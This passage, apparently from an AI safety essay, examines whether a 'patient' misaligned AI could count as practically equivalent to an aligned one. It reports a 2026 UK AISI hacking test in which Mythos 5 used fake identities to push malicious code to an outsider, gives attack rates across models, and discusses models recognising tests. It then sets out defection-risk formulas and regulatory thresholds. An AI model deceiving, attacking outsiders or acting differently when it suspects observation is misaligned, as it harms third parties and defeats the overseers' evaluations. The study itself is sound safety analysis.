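Models can also mistake real work for a test. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs that its models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. This confusion might protect people from a patient AI, which would hold back if it suspected an opportunity was staged. But it could make another kind of AI more dangerous by removing a reason not to do harm.

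### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

The second possibility seems to have played some part in the July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project during a hacking test. Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and that its usual cyber safeguards were off. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and that UK AISI acknowledged its test design had partly enabled it.

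Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the model would have stopped had it known that its target was real. During long tasks, models write summaries of their own work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and had the model continue from there in a simulation. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules.

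An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true attack rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 30%.

The power-seeking forecasts also warrant caution because they rely on a model's statements about what it would do, and Mythos 5's actions differed from its statements.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it did not try.

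| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the rules |
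| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, which by the rule of three puts an upper limit of 1% on its attack rate. But the runs were three attempts at each of 100 challenges, and if the challenge largely determines what the model does, the limit is nearer 3%. The upper limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is lower, at 0.6%, but its stated reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles. It might well have attacked if attacking had been easier, so its clean record is weak evidence about easier opportunities.

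Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop in attacks, while UK AISI says it cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

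If Mythos 5.1 were as willing to attack as Mythos 5 when it did not suspect a test, and never attacked when it did, it would have had to suspect a test in about 99.5% of runs to lower the rate from 60% to 0.3%. Training therefore probably explains part of the drop, unless the model recognized almost every test. Researchers cannot check this by counting the runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a suspicion, because that reasoning may omit some.

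A model's belief that nothing is real can also bias results upward. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could be hurt, in which case the 32% figure overstates how often it would attack on the real internet.

Mythos 5 persisted where a patient AI would have waited. Still, the July test showed what the model would do to real people, because it accidentally gave the model an opportunity to harm them. Anthropic reports that UK AISI's hacking tests no longer include internet access by default. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like the situations in which a patient AI would act.

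## How low the risk must be for patience to count as safe

An aligned AI could also cause a catastrophe by making a disastrous mistake, obeying a criminal who had stolen it, or losing its good aims when somebody tampered with its training. So anyone arguing against practical equivalence has to show how much more harm a patient misaligned AI would do than an aligned AI in the same job, not just that it carries some risk.

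### The excess over an aligned AI

Let D_P be the expected harm from the patient AI over T years, and D_A the expected harm from an aligned AI with the same tasks, permissions and safeguards. The two are practically equivalent over that period if

D_P − D_A ≤ ε,

where ε (epsilon) is the largest excess people are prepared to ignore. Read strictly, practical equivalence sets ε at zero, and almost any AI with a real chance of defecting would fail. A small positive ε makes the test usable.

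If every catastrophe did the same harm, the test would only need to compare probabilities. Let a be the yearly rate of catastrophe from accidents and misuse, which both AIs share, and x the patient AI's extra rate from defection. The excess chance of catastrophe over T years is

e^(−aT) × (1 − e^(−xT)).

For example, if a is 0.1% a year and x is 0.01% a year, the aligned AI has a 4.9% chance of causing a catastrophe within fifty years and the patient AI has a 5.4% chance, about half a percentage point more.

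Because of the first factor, the patient AI looks better when the aligned AI it is compared with is less safe. If a were 5% a year, the excess would fall to 0.04 points, because an accident would probably come first. A claim that the two are equivalent is therefore meaningful only if the aligned AI is reasonably safe.

An aligned AI can be much less likely to defect than one with a latent disposition to do so, even if it might later acquire that disposition. If an aligned AI had a 0.1% chance each year of acquiring the disposition, and a 0.01% chance each year of defecting after that, its chance of defecting within fifty years would be about 0.012%. An AI with the disposition from the start would have a 0.5% chance, about forty times as high.

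Defection may also do more harm than an accident, since an AI that has seized power will try to stop people from recovering. If a defection did ten times the harm of an accident, the example's 0.01% rate of defection would add as much expected harm as its 0.1% rate of accidents. Harms short of defection, such as the sabotage of safety research in Redwood Research's story, also add to the risk.

The argument for ignoring a tiny excess risk is that everybody already ignores tiny risks. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) points out that even crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He would not be concerned by an AI model with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. A difference in motive that added only this much risk would not matter in practice.

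A one in a million chance of killing everyone is harder to dismiss, because with 8 billion people alive it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to multiply very small probabilities by very large harms.

The objection to equivalence is that if an AI is willing to defect, its excess rate depends on circumstances nobody controls. Suppose the excess rate is 0.001% a year in ordinary times but 10% a year during a war or a breakdown of monitoring. If such times make up 1% of the period, the average is about 0.1% a year, a hundred times the ordinary rate. Keeping the average down to 0.01% would require limiting the dangerous times to about eight hours a year. Accidents also become more likely in a war, but they do so for both AIs, so the increase mostly cancels out of the excess. An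 estimate of the excess therefore holds only for the conditions it assumes, and a patient AI has reason to act when those conditions fail.

### From a total limit to a yearly one

If people will accept a total probability L of defection over T years, the highest constant rate they can allow is

h = −ln(1 − L)/T.

For a 1% limit over a century, this is 0.01005/100, or about 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Total limit | Yearly rate if the limit covers 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
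|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 95 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |

A yearly defection risk of 1 in 10,000 stays within a 0.1% limit for a decade, but it adds up to about 1% over a century. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 independent years without a defection to show that the yearly risk is that low.

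These rates apply to all copies together. If a million copies have independent triggers, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows each copy only 1 in 10 billion. Doubt about whether the AI has the disposition raises the allowed rate. With a 25% chance that the AI has it, a 1% limit on total risk allows a 4% chance of defection if it does, or about 1 in 2,500 a year.

A risk limit applied to each new model can also let the total risk grow larger than anyone intended. Häggström discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to every release. At 2% each, the cumulative chance of extinction would pass 50% with the 35th release.

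### A cap of 1% a month

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a much looser limit. Its fourth option for regulating AI companies would cap the existential risk each company may incur, for example at 1% a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk for a coming period, and the regulator would use a weighted average of their estimates.

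The 1% monthly cap is based on three companies in the 18-month scenario that Gan's model of risk ceilings also uses. If each company runs a 1% risk per month, their combined chance of catastrophe over the 18 months is 1 − 0.99^54, or 42%, close to the 40% that the AI Futures Project thinks regulation could achieve. If the cap stretched development to 30 months, it would allow a 60% chance. Risk would be lower early and higher later, so the AI Futures Project expects the actual monthly maximum to be above 1%.

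The proposal is meant for a limited period. The AI Futures Project thinks regulation in the United States alone could gain about a year at most before China caught up, and it sets the example cap at what it thinks is achievable in that time. If one company took the full risk allowed every month for ten years, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^120, or 70%. If three companies each did so, it would be 97%. The monthly cap allows about 1,200 times as much risk per year as a limit of 1% per century.

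A monthly cap is also poorly suited to a patient AI. An AI certain to wait ten years before defecting adds no risk in its first 119 months, so it could pass every assessment until the last. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a related weakness in its system, which would reward companies for keeping near-term risk low but might not reward long-run alignment research enough.

### Limits for aircraft and reactors

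The AI Futures Project calls the risk in its own example "enormously high" and contrasts it with a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that allows at most a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* covers how manufacturers calculate this kind of average probability.

A single AI running day and night with a one-in-a-billion chance of defecting each hour would have a 0.09% chance of defecting within a century, well within a 1% limit. A million such copies with independent triggers would average almost nine defections a year. The aviation figure works because it is paired with the fleet-wide requirement that Rushby and colleagues describe, which covers the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. An equivalent requirement for an AI model would cover every copy for as long as any copy runs.

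Aviation rules also become stricter as the possible harm grows. The International Federation of Airworthiness cites European rules for new vertical take-off aircraft, which in the strictest category allow minor failures at a rate of up to one in a thousand but catastrophic ones at only one in a billion. On that principle, the limit for an event that could disempower humanity should be lower than the limit for a crash.

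The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a subsidiary goal closer to the yearly limit derived above: one in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to a reactor's core. At that rate, one reactor would have a 1% chance of core damage in a century, and a hundred reactors would average one damaged core a century. Core damage need not harm the public, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material in. For a large release, the NRC proposed a frequency of one in a million per reactor-year in its policy statement, but only for further study (NRC, 1998). The NRC also insists that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

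CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a report from a European think tank, finds that government agencies in such industries commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers. Developers must then show that their products are safe enough. There is no comparable accepted figure for AI. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put 98 statements to 166 experts, says it is unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set them alone.

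### When waiting is dangerous too

If no aligned AI is available and the alternative is to do without advanced AI, a patient misaligned AI could fail the test for practical equivalence and still reduce the total risk. For example, humanity might face a 0.3% yearly risk of catastrophe from other causes, which a capable AI would cut to 0.1%. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe would be 26% without the AI. It would be 9.5% with an aligned AI and nearly twice that, 18%, with a patient misaligned one that adds 0.1% a year of its own.

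Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this kind of comparison to the people now alive. He likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will eventually die too. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, it cures ageing and they have 1,400 years left on average. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

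Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate while they wait, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk of the launch. Waiting saves expected years of life until that risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research removes 10% of the risk each year, r is 0.105 and people should launch once the risk has fallen to 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about nine years to fall that far.

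The same reasoning works for humanity if the only aim is to avoid extinction. Let b be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and assume that a successful launch would end that risk. The best time to launch is when the risk from launching has fallen to b/(b + r).

| Cost of waiting | Launch risk worth taking if research removes 5% of it a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
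| Existing people die at 1 in 40 a year | 32% | 19% | 3.4% |
| Humanity faces a 1% yearly risk of extinction | 16% | 8.7% | 1.4% |
| Humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

If research stopped making progress, r would be zero and the formula for humanity would give 100%. A constant background risk makes extinction certain eventually, so any chance of escaping it is better than waiting forever. If the background risk fell fast enough that its total over all time was finite, waiting could be the better choice.

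Both formulas treat the danger as a single event at launch, but a patient AI would remain dangerous afterwards. If we add a constant yearly rate of defection, λ, to Bostrom's simplest model, life expectancy after the launch becomes 1/(m₁ + λ), which equals 40 years when λ is about 2.4% a year. By that standard, existing people would break even with an AI that had a 70% chance of killing them all within fifty years, because ordinary mortality is just as high. An AI that met this break-even standard would still be far from equivalent to an aligned one.

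Bostrom's results depend on how well people could live without superintelligence. If medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, waiting fifty years for safer AI would do less harm than waiting ten years does now. Valuing distant years less also favours a later launch in the basic model, because most of the benefit lies centuries ahead. In a more detailed version, Bostrom often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, so that researchers can study the finished system. He stresses that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, and that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become a permanent ban.

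### Future generations and consent

According to a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom had also planned to analyse the question in terms of minimising existential risk, but left that analysis to future work that "might never get done". Häggström objects strongly to that choice in *Full speed ahead!*. Bostrom's earlier writing made future generations central, and many people alive today care about them too.

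Counting future people greatly lowers the acceptable launch risk. In the table, it falls from 19% to 0.9%, with the same rate of research, when we move from the deaths of existing people to a 0.1% risk of extinction. Counting future people also lengthens the horizon for a patient AI. An excess risk of 0.01% a year comes to 0.1% over ten years, but to 9.5% over a thousand if successors keep inheriting the disposition.

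Bostrom's measure also treats a 19% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 19% of people, because he says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of the population killed. Few people would agree to kill 19% of humanity so that the rest could live longer. Anyone who cares about what comes after them should think the gamble is even worse, because it might leave no one alive.

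Häggström expects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. Even so, the surgery comparison has a weakness, because a patient decides about their own operation, while a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone.

Häggström accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would give each of them a veto and amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority might approve a risk far above 1 in 10,000 a year, or refuse one far below it, so consent cannot replace a numerical limit. But consent is relevant to who may choose ε, and an AI company that expects to profit from a patient AI is a poor judge of how much excess risk everybody else should ignore.
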